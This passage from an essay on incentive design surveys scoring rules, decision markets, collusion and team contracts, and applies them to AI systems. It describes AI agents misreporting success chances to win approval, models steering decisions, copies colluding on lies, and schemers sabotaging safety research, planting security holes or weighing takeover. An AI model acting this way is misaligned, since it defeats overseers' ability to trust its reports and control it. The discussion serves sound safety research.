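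A market pays traders for correcting earlier forecasts, so a trader can gain by steering the decision towards the action that earlier traders misjudged most, which is not necessarily the most predictable one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example about solar and wind power, in which a trader can expect to earn 2/9 by lying and nothing by being honest.

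Bonuses help less here. Suppose the trader also gets a bonus *b* if the developer finishes on time. Under the Brier rule, hiring A is worth 0.01 + 0.7*b* to the trader and hiring B is worth 0.8*b*, so a bonus above 0.1 is enough. But if B's chance of finishing on time were 70.1%, the bonus would have to be above 10. No fixed bonus is always large enough, because the two actions' chances of success can be arbitrarily close. A bonus does limit the damage, though. A correction never earns more than 1, so the trader's choice lowers the probability of success by at most 1/*b*.

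### Choosing at random

A principal who wants honest forecasts for every action can get them by choosing at random, with some chance of taking each one. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty only if every action has a positive probability whatever the forecasts are. They divide the usual score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. An action with probability *d* then contributes *d* × (1/*d*) × its score to expected pay, so *d* cancels. Each forecaster expects the same pay as if the principal tried every action, and gains nothing by influencing the choice.

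Suppose the company builds the design with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. It multiplies the payment by 1/0.99 in the first case and by 100 in the second. An honest consultant expects 0.75 for the forecast of A and 0.8125 for the forecast of B, or 1.5625 in total. Claiming that A has a 20% chance still switches the decision, but it now lowers the expected payment for A by 0.09, the square of the error, and leaves the expected payment for B unchanged.

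The company pays for this in two ways. Its expected bill is now $156.25, because it is in effect buying two forecasts. It also sometimes builds the wrong design, and making that less likely increases the largest payment it might have to make:

| Chance of building the worse design | Average loss from building it | Largest possible payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $2,500 | $10,000 |
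| 0.1% | $250 | $100,000 |
| 0.01% | $25 | $1,000,000 |

In a decision market whose estimate starts at 50%, giving an action only a 1% chance of being chosen raises the principal's worst-case bill from $25 to $2,500. A trader who moved the estimate the wrong way could owe $7,500, which the principal couldn't collect if payments had a floor. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that moves the market creator's risk to a third party. That would help a principal who can't afford a rare large payout, but she would still sometimes have to take the worse action.

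With a fixed budget, adding actions also leaves the principal less probability to put on the best one. If she can spend at most $1,000 and the unscaled bill for an action could reach $25, she must choose that action with a probability of at least 2.5%. With 40 such actions, these minimums add up to 100%, so she could not favour the best one.

The harder problem is getting traders to believe the manager. Once she learns that one developer is slower, she has good reason not to hire that developer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to risk doing it anyway isn't credible. Traders who don't believe the promise have the same incentives as in the original market. The scheme seems better suited to low-stakes, repeated choices, such as which version of a web page to show, than to a one-time choice of product design.

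A less extreme way of randomising avoids the huge payments. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, the principal chooses each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, and the payment depends only on the reports and on whether the action succeeds. With the two designs, she would build A two thirds of the time. Her chance of shipping on time would be about 42% instead of 50%, a large loss just to get an honest report on a design she doesn't want.

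### Giving the adviser a share

The principal can avoid randomising by asking for a recommendation instead of a full set of forecasts, and giving the adviser a stake in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer study *decision scoring rules*, which pay the adviser based on the forecast for the recommended action and the outcome after the principal takes it. They show that, apart from degenerate cases, every rule that never rewards a bad recommendation amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the principal's project.

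A fixed number of free shares is enough to get the best recommendation. To learn the expected value as well, the principal can sell shares at a rising price. Suppose a full share pays 1 if the product ships on time, and the price rises steadily from zero, so that someone who holds a fraction *m* of a share buys more at a price of *m* per share. A consultant who recommends A buys until the price reaches 0.5, and the principal can infer the 50% estimate from the size of the purchase. The consultant's expected profit is 0.125, compared with about 0.03 for recommending B. Doubling these payments and adding a flat 1 gives the Brier payment with a bonus of 1, so the consultant who expected $125 in effect held shares.

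To keep the expert from steering the decision, the principal mostly gives up information. As with sabotage, she can't also reward the expert for predicting which of two equally good outcomes will occur. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate what happens if she tries, using the quadratic rule for several outcomes. Suppose the best action leads to ten equally likely outcomes and another is certain to lead to a bad one. An honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one. They add that with several experts, the principal shouldn't allow short-selling, because it would let an expert profit from the project's failure.

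Hudson's main objection is that giving the adviser a share in the principal's utility requires the principal to specify that utility, which is difficult in a complicated setting. The scheme can also fail if the outcome changes what she wants or her ability to report it. Both problems are more serious with a very capable AI adviser, because its reward would depend on whatever she managed to measure.

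### Paying off an outside stake

So far, the adviser has cared about the decision only because it affects the payment for the forecast, but many advisers also have a stake in the decision itself. Suppose a consultant forecasts whether demand will be high, and the company will expand its factory if the forecast is at least 60%. The expansion would bring the consultant a further contract worth $30. Under the Brier rule, exaggerating from *p* to 60% costs the consultant (0.6 − *p*)² × $100 on average. That is less than $30 for any *p* above about 5%, so almost every consultant who believed the probability was below 60% would report 60%.

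Boutilier's *compensation rules*, as Chen and colleagues describe them, compensate the expert for the loss when the principal takes an action the expert likes less. Here, the company pays the consultant $30 whenever it decides not to expand. The consultant no longer has a financial reason to prefer either decision, and the Brier payment rewards honesty as usual. Boutilier's model assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event, as when demand doesn't depend on the size of the factory.

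The price is at most $30, but the company has to know how much the contract is worth to the consultant, who has a reason to overstate it. If the contract is really worth $40, the $10 that the compensation doesn't cover is enough to make anyone who believes a figure between about 28% and 60% exaggerate. If the company overestimates the contract's worth, a consultant whose belief is just above the threshold will report a lower figure to collect the compensation.

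Often the principal can't offer compensation at all. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an AI agent that reports its chance of succeeding at a task and needs approval to act without human review. Its training rewards both accuracy and being allowed to act. In the main example, the principal wants to approve any agent whose true chance is at least 40%. Overstating the chance by *x* lowers the agent's reward by *x*², and approval raises it by 0.09, so the agent will exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get approval. If the principal approves every report of 40% or more, she will approve agents whose true chance is as low as 10%.

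She can correct for this by raising the bar to 70%. Agents with a true chance between 40% and 70% will then report 70%, and agents below 40% won't find it worthwhile to exaggerate that much. She approves exactly the agents she wanted to, whatever the mix, but some of their reports are now inaccurate. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this kind of distortion is unavoidable whenever perfect screening is possible, because any approval rule that sorts the agents correctly rewards some of them for misreporting. A charge equal to the value of approval would restore honesty, much as compensation does, but it wouldn't improve the decisions.

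The loss is therefore small if the principal uses the report only to decide on approval. It is larger if someone else relies on the number, such as a clinician reading a triage score. The principal also has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If approval is actually worth 0.16, agents with a 30% chance will clear the 70% bar. If it is worth more than 0.36, even a bar of 100% won't keep out agents whose chance is just below 40%. She can then screen correctly only by sometimes refusing agents that clear the bar.

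### Setting two forecasters against each other

Under Hudson's *joint scoring rules*, the principal asks at least two forecasters about every action, takes one action, and rewards each forecaster with their own score for that action minus the other forecasters' average score. With two forecasters, one's gain is the other's loss. An action that is easy to predict raises both scores equally, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the principal towards it. The principal does not have to choose at random or state what she values.

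The principal also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, she takes the most favourable forecast for each action and picks the action whose forecast is best. With the two designs and Brier scores, this works as follows:

- If both forecasters are honest, she builds A and each expects zero.
- If both claim that A has a 20% chance, she would build B. Either of them can do better by reporting 50% for A, which gets A built and wins 0.09 from the other.
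- If both claim that B has a 60% chance, she would also build B. Either can report the true 25% without changing the decision, because the other's 60% still counts, and win about 0.12.

Every set of reports that would lead to the wrong design therefore gives at least one forecaster a reason to change their report. Hudson proves the general result that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, the principal takes the action she most prefers and the forecasts for it are honest. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this for principals with any consistent preferences, so ordinary competition for accuracy wouldn't produce the same incentives.

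The forecasters can still lie somewhat about actions that the principal doesn't take. She can get strict honesty about more of these actions by randomising. Unlike in a decision market, she can randomise only among actions she would be willing to take, and give the terrible ones no chance. She could instead always take an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. Honesty about every action would then be the only equilibrium, but even a slight error by one forecaster would make her take an arbitrary action.

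The scheme remains manageable when there are many actions, because the principal can compare one half of the options with the other and repeat with the better half. A thousand options take about ten comparisons. Hudson also gives a shortcut, in which one forecaster first predicts which action the principal will choose, and the principal then compares that action with all the rest.

With a second forecaster, the principal loses less information and makes fewer bad decisions, but may not save money. The scores sum to zero, so the principal would pay nothing overall if payments could be negative. If they can't, each forecaster needs a flat fee of 1 to cover the largest possible loss, which comes to $200 for two. That is more than the $125 for a single consultant with a bonus, although the company no longer has to specify its preferences in the payment rule. In AI training, the fee costs nothing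 because rewards aren't money.

Using more than two forecasters adds fees and can weaken the result. Averaging the forecasts seems more natural than having the principal trust the most favourable one, but Hudson's theorem covers averaging only when there are two forecasters. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others. In the first version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proves that averaging works for larger groups if forecasters can form coalitions, since all the others can then act together against a liar.

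#### The experiments

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A simulated principal used the predictions to choose actions, favouring those with higher expected utility. Hudson deliberately set up the training so that the model could improve its score by changing the principal's choice. Developers wouldn't normally do that, but Hudson argues that the same behaviour could arise if a model searches for high-scoring predictions, or if developers keep the models that score best.

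Without correction, the model became very accurate about the actions the principal took, because it steered her towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her utility levelled off early. Under zero-sum training, both her utility and the accuracy across all actions kept improving. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used Brier scores or sampled more than two predictions.

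In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and compared three ways of retraining them. The first stopped rewarding the model for its effect on the choice. The second scored the model's prediction against an identical copy and had nearly the same effect. The third randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different predictions, then scored them against each other. It reduced steering faster and further than the first method. Hudson suggests that when the predictions differ slightly, the scoring rewards the more accurate one for getting its action chosen, which may help the model unlearn steering.

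Oesterheld has questioned how much the second forecaster adds. The result for identical copies supports that doubt, at least where developers can directly remove the reward for steering. In the theory, too, the second forecaster knows nothing that the first doesn't, and serves only as a benchmark to cancel the advantage of an easy question. The principal could use her own benchmark, but a poor one would recreate the decision market's problem, because the forecaster would steer her towards the action on which the benchmark was least accurate. A second forecaster is a useful benchmark if it is as good as the first on every action.

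#### Shared information and collusion

Hudson's theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that design A has a 50% chance and design C has 60%. Both forecasters know the figure for C, but one wrongly believes that A has a 68% chance and reports it. If the principal averages honest forecasts, she gets 59% for A and 60% for C, so she builds C and nobody earns anything. But the better-informed forecaster can claim that C has a 50% chance, get A built and win about 0.03 from the rival's mistake. Using the most favourable forecast for each design wouldn't help, because the principal would then build A even if both forecasters were honest.

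Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasts come from one model, and the experiment with slightly different predictions produced no sign of dishonesty. But those predictions differed only by random noise, so the experiment is weak evidence about forecasters with different sources of information.

Collusion is a greater concern when the same model makes both forecasts. Two forecasters can't increase their combined reward by colluding, because the total is fixed, and either could increase its own reward by breaking an agreement to lie. But if both wanted the company to build B for some other reason, they could report the same false figures and get the same reward as if they had been honest. Two copies of one model might do this without communicating, since each could expect the other to reason the same way.

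## Payments that deter harm when actions can be seen

A principal who sees only what forecasters report and what happens afterwards must base rewards on those. If she can also see what each forecaster does, she can pay for actions directly. In some groups, this removes the incentive to do harm and costs her nothing, as long as the forecasters believe she would pay.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, analyse a principal who can influence agents only by promising them payments. The payments must be zero or more and can depend on what everyone does, and the agents trust her to keep her word. She didn't design the situation the agents are in, and she can't forbid actions or impose fines. A network manager who can't change the communication protocol is in roughly this position.

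The agents need only be rational in the weak sense that they never choose a *dominated* action. An action is dominated if some other action does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and sometimes does better. A set of promises is a *k-implementation* of an outcome if agents who avoid dominated actions must produce that outcome, and the principal then pays at most *k* in total.

Suppose two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent gets 6 from having the fast server alone and 4 from having the slow one alone. If both choose the same server, each gets half as much. The principal wants them to use different servers, so she promises 10 to the first agent if both choose the fast server, and 10 to the second if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now better for the first agent whatever the second does, and the slow server is better for the second agent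 whatever the first does. They therefore choose different servers, so the principal pays nothing.

### What a single outcome costs

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the price of an outcome *z* is

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ)],

where *U*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff before any promises and *z*₋ᵢ is what the outcome requires of everyone else. In other words, the principal works out the most that each agent could gain by being the only one to deviate from *z*, then adds up these gains.

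She can't pay less, because an agent who expects the others to follow the plan must earn at least as much by following it as by deviating. She also doesn't need to pay more. She promises each agent enough to make the planned action best even if the others deviate, so none of them deviates, and she pays only what she owes when everyone follows the plan.

A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which no agent can gain by changing only their own action. All the gains in the formula are zero at such an outcome, so an outcome costs nothing exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium. The promises are still useful, because there may be several equilibria and the agents might otherwise settle on a bad one. They also make the planned action best for each agent whatever the others do. This stronger guarantee costs nothing extra, because a principal who only wanted *z* to be a Nash equilibrium would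 have to pay the same amount.

The server plan is unfair to the second agent, who always gets the slow server. The principal can fix this by tossing a coin, privately telling each agent which server to use, and adjusting her promises to match. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this costs nothing either, and that the same method works for any equilibrium in which agents choose at random.

Suppose *n* contractors each write part of a program, and each would gain $3 by skipping a test while everyone else runs it. By the formula, the principal must pay 3*n* dollars, a $3 bonus for each contractor, to get them all to run the test. She has to pay because limited liability again prevents her from imposing fines. A $3 fine for skipping the test would deter them just as well, and it would cost her nothing.

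Now suppose that a contractor who skips the test alone stands out and loses $1, but if two or more skip it, each of them gains $3. Everyone running the test is then a Nash equilibrium, so the principal can sustain it without paying anything. Everyone skipping is also an equilibrium, but the principal can rule it out by promising $3 to each contractor who runs the test while someone else skips it.

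The contractors have to believe this promise, and she has to be able to keep it. If one of them skips the test by mistake, she owes each of the others $3. Monderer and Tennenholtz warn that such failures could oblige the principal to make payments she never expected to make. The last column below assumes that each contractor independently has a 1% chance of skipping by mistake.

| Contractors | Price if skipping pays alone | Price if it pays only in company | Payment after one mistake | Average payment with a 1% chance of mistakes |
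|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $30 | $0 | $27 | $2.57 |
| 100 | $300 | $0 | $297 | $187 |
| 1,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $2,997 | $2,970 |

With a thousand contractors, somebody almost always makes a mistake, so the free arrangement costs nearly as much as the expensive one. If skipping were worthwhile only once half the group did it, the principal could limit her promises to that case, and a few mistakes would cost her nothing.

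### Finding the cheapest payments

The price of one outcome is easy to calculate because the principal only has to compare each agent's action with that agent's alternatives, holding everyone else's actions fixed. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million possible outcomes, but pricing any one of them takes only 40 comparisons, four for each agent.

She would often accept any of several outcomes, which can save her money. Suppose two agents play a guessing game in which the loser could always have gained 2 by choosing differently. Holding them to any single outcome costs her 2. If she only wants them to play without cheating, and cheating already earns them less than playing fairly, she doesn't have to pay anything.

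Finding the cheapest promises for a set of outcomes is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast general method. Monderer and Tennenholtz stated this result, but Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) report in *Game Implementation* that the original proof contained an error. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even with two agents and a budget of zero. The principal has to decide which acceptable action should beat each unacceptable one, and these choices interact because a promise is free only if it depends on an action nobody ends up taking. The problem remains NP-hard when each agent has only two actions and is affected by only three other agents.

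This makes the cheapest scheme hard to find, but it doesn't make good conduct expensive. The principal can always pick one acceptable outcome, calculate its price and use that as an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest scheme.

Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma (2024), in *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes*, study agents who are jointly responsible for a system, such as authorities that each maintain part of a road network. In one example, a system needs two components, each owned by a different agent and each with a 50% chance of working. A repair costs 0.3 and always succeeds, while a system failure costs each agent 1. Each agent therefore loses 0.3 if both repair and expects to lose 0.75 if neither does. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, because if only one agent repairs, that agent's expected loss is 0.8 and the other's is 0.5, so neither gains by changing its choice alone.

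Balcan and colleagues remove the bad equilibrium by giving each agent slightly more than 0.05 for a repair, about 0.1 in total. Their general result for two agents implies that half of this is enough, because if the principal subsidises one agent, that agent will repair whatever the other does, and the other will then prefer to repair too. In this example, k-implementation reduces the cost to zero. The principal promises each agent 0.05 for repairing when the other doesn't, and since both then repair, she pays neither.

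Agents may also avoid free information. In a second example, the components have a 40% and a 10% chance of working, and both agents repair at a cost of 0.3 each. If an inspection reveals that the first component is broken, both agents may give up on repairs and lose 1 each, because neither gains by repairing alone. An agent who foresees this would rather not inspect. The principal can prevent it by offering the first agent slightly more than 0.2 for a repair after such an inspection.

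For larger groups, Balcan and colleagues prove that finding the best subsidy is NP-hard, both for maintenance and for games in which agents share the cost of a service. But without a subsidy, the waste can grow exponentially with the number of agents when the system needs every component. They suggest learning from similar cases. A government that oversees many road projects can use past ones to choose a subsidy for the next, and they prove that choosing well doesn't require an exponential number of past projects.

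### When agents collude

The formula for the price assumes that agents deviate one at a time, but they may be able to deviate together and share the proceeds. Monderer and Tennenholtz point out that colluding agents could take advantage of the principal's promises. In the server example, the agents get a total of 10 by following the plan, but 16 if both choose the fast server and collect the payment promised to the first agent.

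The principal could have avoided this by promising only 1 to the first agent and 4 to the second, which would still have made the planned choices best. The agents could then have got at most 8 by sharing a server, so they would have had no reason to collude.

If contractors can make binding side deals, smaller promises don't help with those who gain from skipping the test only when others skip it too. Ten such contractors can earn a total of $30 by all skipping it, so the principal must pay at least $30 to stop them. Paying $3 to each contractor who runs the test, whatever the others do, is enough. Collusion therefore raises the price for *n* contractors from nothing to $3*n*, the same as for a shortcut that benefits a contractor who takes it alone.

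*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) surveys a Russian research tradition that has studied similar problems since 1969. In its basic model, actions are costly to the agents and doing nothing is free. When the principal can see the actions, the least she can pay for a plan is the sum of the agents' costs. Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives the same amount, because an agent can gain at most the cost of doing its part by deviating.

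According to results by Goubko that Novikov reports, these payments withstand collusion when each agent's pay depends on everyone's actions. Following the plan is then the best choice for every coalition as well as for every individual. If each agent's pay depends only on its own action, coalitions may gain by deviating from the plan.

For example, suppose careful work costs each of two programmers 4 if both do it, because they have to reconcile their changes, but only 1 if one does it alone. If the principal pays 4 to anyone who works carefully, the programmers can agree that only one will, and share a profit of 3. She can prevent this by paying a lone careful worker only 1, which leaves no profit to share. If she can't base one programmer's pay on what the other does, she has to pay each 7, which raises her total cost from 8 to 14.

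In general, finding the smallest extra payments means solving a linear program whose number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the principal sees only the combined result, coalitions can also shift work between members without her noticing.

Copies of one AI model might all take the same shortcut without agreeing to, just as two identical forecasters might tell the same lie. In that case, payments to deter the shortcut shouldn't be based on what one copy would gain by deviating alone. A company that runs a thousand copies may therefore have to pay for good conduct even if good conduct is a Nash equilibrium.

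### When seeing the action is not enough

Sometimes the principal can see what an agent does but can't tell whether it was the right thing to do. Suppose an AI agent should report some faults to a human and fix others itself, and only the agent knows which kind it has found. Fixing a fault it should report is worth 7 more to the agent than reporting it, and reporting a fault it should fix is worth 1 more than fixing it. To get the right action in both cases, the bonus for reporting would have to be at least 7 more than the bonus for fixing when the fault should be reported, and at least 1 less when it should be fixed. The principal has to set the same bonuses for both kinds of fault, so no budget is large enough. The numbers come from an example by Monderer and Tennenholtz, who prove that no payments can produce the right action in both cases.

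Payments can sometimes work even when players have private information. Monderer and Tennenholtz also study auctions for bundles of goods, where bidders can save effort by reporting values for only some of the bundles. They show that for one family of auctions, an outsider can get bidders to limit their reports this way at no cost, without knowing what the goods are worth to them.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

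AI agents usually act through software, so a company can keep a record of what they do. Deliberate mistakes in research are harder to detect. The company would also need to offer something the system values, and convince the system that the company will deliver it.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) proposes such payments for *schemers*, AI systems that secretly work against their developers. It focuses on early schemers, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. The developer would give a foundation money earmarked for the AI's interests. In return, the AI might stop sabotaging safety research, demonstrate its misalignment or report security holes. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

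In the formula's terms, the proposal depends on early schemers having little to gain by deviating. An AI that can't take over would have to rely on a later model taking over and either sharing its goals or choosing to reward it. Humans are in a better position to make an offer, because they already exist and can negotiate openly.

The payment needed to deter the AI depends on its goals. Suppose it has a 1% chance of seizing everything. If it values each dollar equally up to $1 million and doesn't care about having more, a guaranteed $10,000 is worth as much to it as that chance. If it values every dollar equally without limit, it would want a guaranteed 1% of everything. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Making deals with early schemers* calls the case for deals extremely strong because some schemers may want only a limited amount.

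A developer has to promise more when the AI doubts that it will pay. If the AI thinks there is only a one in four chance of payment, a $10,000 promise has to rise to $40,000, and a developer who keeps the promise pays the full amount. Redwood Research considers credibility the central bottleneck and notes that implausibly high offers may reduce it. Developers also damage their credibility by training models on invented facts, since an offer could also be invented.

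AI systems aren't legal persons and can't rely on courts to enforce a contract, so the foundation's trustees would represent them. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) presents an alternative that relies more on particular people keeping their promises and less on how courts would decide unfamiliar cases.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats human credibility as an easier problem to solve and gives more weight to other obstacles. One is that humans can't trust the AI either. They can quickly check a demonstration of misalignment, but they may not know for years whether the AI refrained from sabotage. The post therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon, which would also reduce the need for long-term promises from humans.

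It also argues that the people negotiating may not have the authority to offer what the AI wants, since a company can't commit governments or future generations. Deals might also be worthwhile only briefly. If AI capabilities rise very fast, a developer could go from controlling a model without a deal to having one that would reject any offer the developer could realistically make.

An AI that is easy to satisfy presents a different problem. Suppose it wants only a high reward score, which costs its developer almost nothing. According to the taxonomy, withholding something so cheap may be wrong, but a developer who gives it away unconditionally can't also use it as payment. The taxonomy treats inconsistent goals as less of an obstacle, as long as the AI behaves better because of the offer and responds to whether humans deliver what they offered. Anchor, the simulated agent told to create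 conflict, treated sanctions as more of that conflict, which shows why a developer would need to test for these responses.

Payments for cooperation can also create harmful incentives. Redwood Research expects that some models might accept a deal even though they never schemed, and suggests paying only those that really are scheming and able to help. The LessWrong comment proposes paying something for a bare admission of misalignment and more for compelling evidence, because an admission alone wouldn't convince sceptics. But if a well-behaved model values the payment, even a small reward for an admission gives it a reason to confess falsely. A reward for reporting security holes could likewise lead an AI to create them. The developer could pay only for holes that predate the AI's access to the code, but then couldn't reward the AI for revealing holes it had already planted.

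## Payments that deter harm when actions are hidden in a team

The contractors who each had to run a test cost the principal at most $3 apiece, because she could see who had skipped it. Often she can see only whether the finished program works, so she can base payment only on that. A contractor who skips the test may then be paid anyway.

### The smallest bonus

Suppose one contractor writes the whole program. Testing costs the contractor $3 of effort and raises the chance that the program works from 60% to 90%. The principal pays a bonus *b* if the program works and nothing if it doesn't. Testing is worth 0.9*b* − 3 to the contractor and skipping it is worth 0.6*b*, so the bonus has to be at least $10.

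In general, if care costs *c* and raises the probability of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the incentive constraint is *p*₁*b* − *c* ≥ *p*₀*b*. The smallest bonus that satisfies it is

*b* = *c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

the cost of care divided by the rise in the probability of success.

The principal expects to pay $9 for testing that would cost her $3 if she could see it. The other $6 is the contractor's rent, which equals *p*₀*b*, the amount a contractor who skipped the test would expect to collect. Because limited liability rules out fines, the rent would disappear only if untested programs never worked.

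### How the bill grows with the team

Now suppose that *n* agents work on a project whose success is worth 1 to the principal. Care costs each agent *c*, and if *k* of them take care, the project succeeds with probability *k*/*n*. One careless agent lowers that probability by only 1/*n*, so the smallest bonus for success that makes care worthwhile is *c* divided by 1/*n*, or *nc*. When everyone takes care, the project always succeeds and the principal pays *n* bonuses of *nc*, or *n*²*c* in total. If she could observe care, she would pay only *nc* in total, so hidden actions multiply her payment by *n*.

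The overpayment theorem for forecasts has the same linear growth, but here the cause is that carelessness shows up less clearly in the result of a larger team. With *c* = 0.001, the figures are:

| Agents | Bill if care is visible | Bill if care is hidden | Profit after hidden-care bill | Most profitable number to pay | Profit from paying that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
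| 30 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 17 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.032 | 1.024 | −0.024 | 16 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | −9 | 5 | 0.025 |

With 32 or more agents, the bonuses for a fully careful team cost more than the project is worth. The principal can still make money by paying only *k* of the agents and letting the rest be careless, which earns her (*k*/*n*)(1 − *knc*). Even with 30 agents, she would prefer to pay only 17 and accept a 43% chance of failure. Much of the profit she gives up is then due to the carelessness she tolerates, so it wouldn't appear in her accounts as a payment.

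Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, also find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal observes only joint output. They report that US household data from the Current Population Survey are consistent with this.

### Why a team can't just share what it earns

A partnership has no principal, and its members divide everything they produce. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that such a team can't give all its members the right incentives, however it divides the output. Border (2004) sets out the proof in notes on the paper.

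At the efficient level of effort, the last dollar's worth of each partner's effort adds one dollar to output. A partner who slackens enough to lower output by $1 therefore saves about $1 of effort, and must lose about $1 of pay to be deterred. Nobody can tell who slackened, so each of the *n* partners must lose about $1, or about *n* dollars in total. But if the partners divide all the output among themselves, their combined pay falls by only $1.

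Suppose each of *n* partners chooses an effort *a*, which produces output *a* and costs that partner *a*²/2. Total surplus is highest when each chooses *a* = 1, where a little more effort would cost as much as it produced. If the partners split the output equally, each gets only 1/*n* of what they add, so each chooses *a* = 1/*n*. Ten partners then produce 1 in total instead of 10, and their surplus after the cost of effort is 0.95 instead of 5.

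The team can avoid this problem by agreeing to give up money when output falls short. For example, each of the ten partners could get 0.6 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it doesn't. Full effort costs a partner 0.5, so nobody gains by slacking off alone. This leaves 4 for an outsider even when everyone works. Holmström saw this as a new role for the principal, who runs a scheme that doesn't pay out everything the team makes. He suggested that it gives firms that partly separate ownership from labour an advantage over partnerships.

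The scheme has two serious weaknesses. If nobody else is working, no partner can profitably reach the target alone, so everyone idling is also an equilibrium. The scheme also removes the partners' harmful incentive by giving one to the principal, the outsider who keeps 4 when the team succeeds but almost 10 when it just misses. The principal could therefore profit by bribing one partner to work slightly less.

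### When everyone must take care, and when one careful agent is enough

In the project with *n* agents, each careful agent adds the same amount to the chance of success. In other projects, an agent's care may matter more or less when others are careful too. *Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2006) compared such cases. It defined the *price of unaccountability* as total welfare when the principal can dictate everyone's actions, divided by total welfare under her best contract when she can't see them, taking the worst ratio over all possible values of the project. Welfare here includes the agents' gains as well as hers. The 2012 journal version, written with Eyal Winter, calls this ratio the *price of unobservability* and adds a version based on the principal's profit alone.

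In one example, two agents are each responsible for a task. Taking care costs an agent 1 and raises the chance that its task succeeds from 1/4 to 3/4.

| | Both tasks must succeed | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bonus for each, if both take care | 2.67 | 8 |
| Expected bill for both | 3 | 15 |
| Project value at which she pays both, care visible | 4 | 8 |
| Project value at which she pays both, care hidden | 6 | 102.7 |
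| Price of unaccountability | 3.67 | 1.46 |

When one success is enough, the second agent's care rarely matters because the first has probably succeeded already, so motivating the second agent to take care is very expensive. If care is hidden, the principal does without a second careful agent until the project is worth more than 100, although a project worth 8 would justify one. A principal who wants two independent safety checks would face the same problem if she could pay only for the absence of accidents, because each inspector could rely on the other.

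Yet the price of unaccountability is higher when both tasks must succeed. If the project is worth 6, the principal is indifferent between paying both agents and paying neither. Welfare is 0.375 if she pays neither, compared with 1.375 if she could see whether the agents took care. When one success is enough, paying neither works much better for her, because a project with two careless agents still succeeds 44% of the time.

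For *n* agents who must all succeed, with a chance γ each if careless and δ if careful, the price is

(δ/γ)ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 − γ/δ.

This ratio grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents and the same probabilities as before, it is about 19,684. It is this large when the project is worth about 266, because the principal would earn 5 if care were visible but only 0.00025, which is nearly zero, by relying on ten careless agents. Her expected payment to a careful team is only 1.5 times the cost of care, whatever the number of agents. If the project were worth 1,000, she would pay for care and earn about 41, compared with 46 if care were visible.

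Babaioff and colleagues prove that the price is at most 2*n* when each additional careful agent adds less than the one before. They also construct a case in which the principal's profit falls by a factor of at least *n*/2.

They conclude that monitoring is particularly worthwhile when agents' efforts complement each other, because the proportional loss is greatest then. But monitoring costs money, and in the two-agent examples the loss in dollars is greater when efforts substitute for each other. Observing the agents' care would be worth at most 1 to a principal who needs both tasks to succeed, but could be worth 13 to one who needs only one success.

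She may not have to observe every agent. If she observes each agent's care with probability *q*, she can pay *c*/*q* to each agent she sees taking care and nothing otherwise. In the team of 30, she could check each agent with probability 1/30 and pay 0.03 to those she finds being careful. The bonus is the same as before, but she would pay about one agent per project instead of 30, so her expected bill would fall from 0.9 to 0.03 plus the cost of checking.

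### Choosing whom to pay

With many different agents, deciding whom to motivate is a hard problem in itself. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, write the principal's profit from motivating a set of agents *S* as

*g*(*S*) = (1 − Σᵢ *c*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) *f*(*S*),

where *f*(*S*) is the probability of success, success is worth 1, and *m*ᵢ is how much that probability would fall if agent *i* alone stopped taking care. Each term *c*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ is the smallest bonus from before.

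In one of their examples, taking care costs each of two agents 0.25 of the prize. The chance of success is 50% if one agent is careful and 75% if both are. To motivate both, the principal would have to promise each of them the whole prize for success. She does better by promising half the prize to just one agent, which earns her 0.25 on average. She would earn no more if she could see whether the agents took care, so hidden actions cost her nothing here as long as she leaves one agent out.

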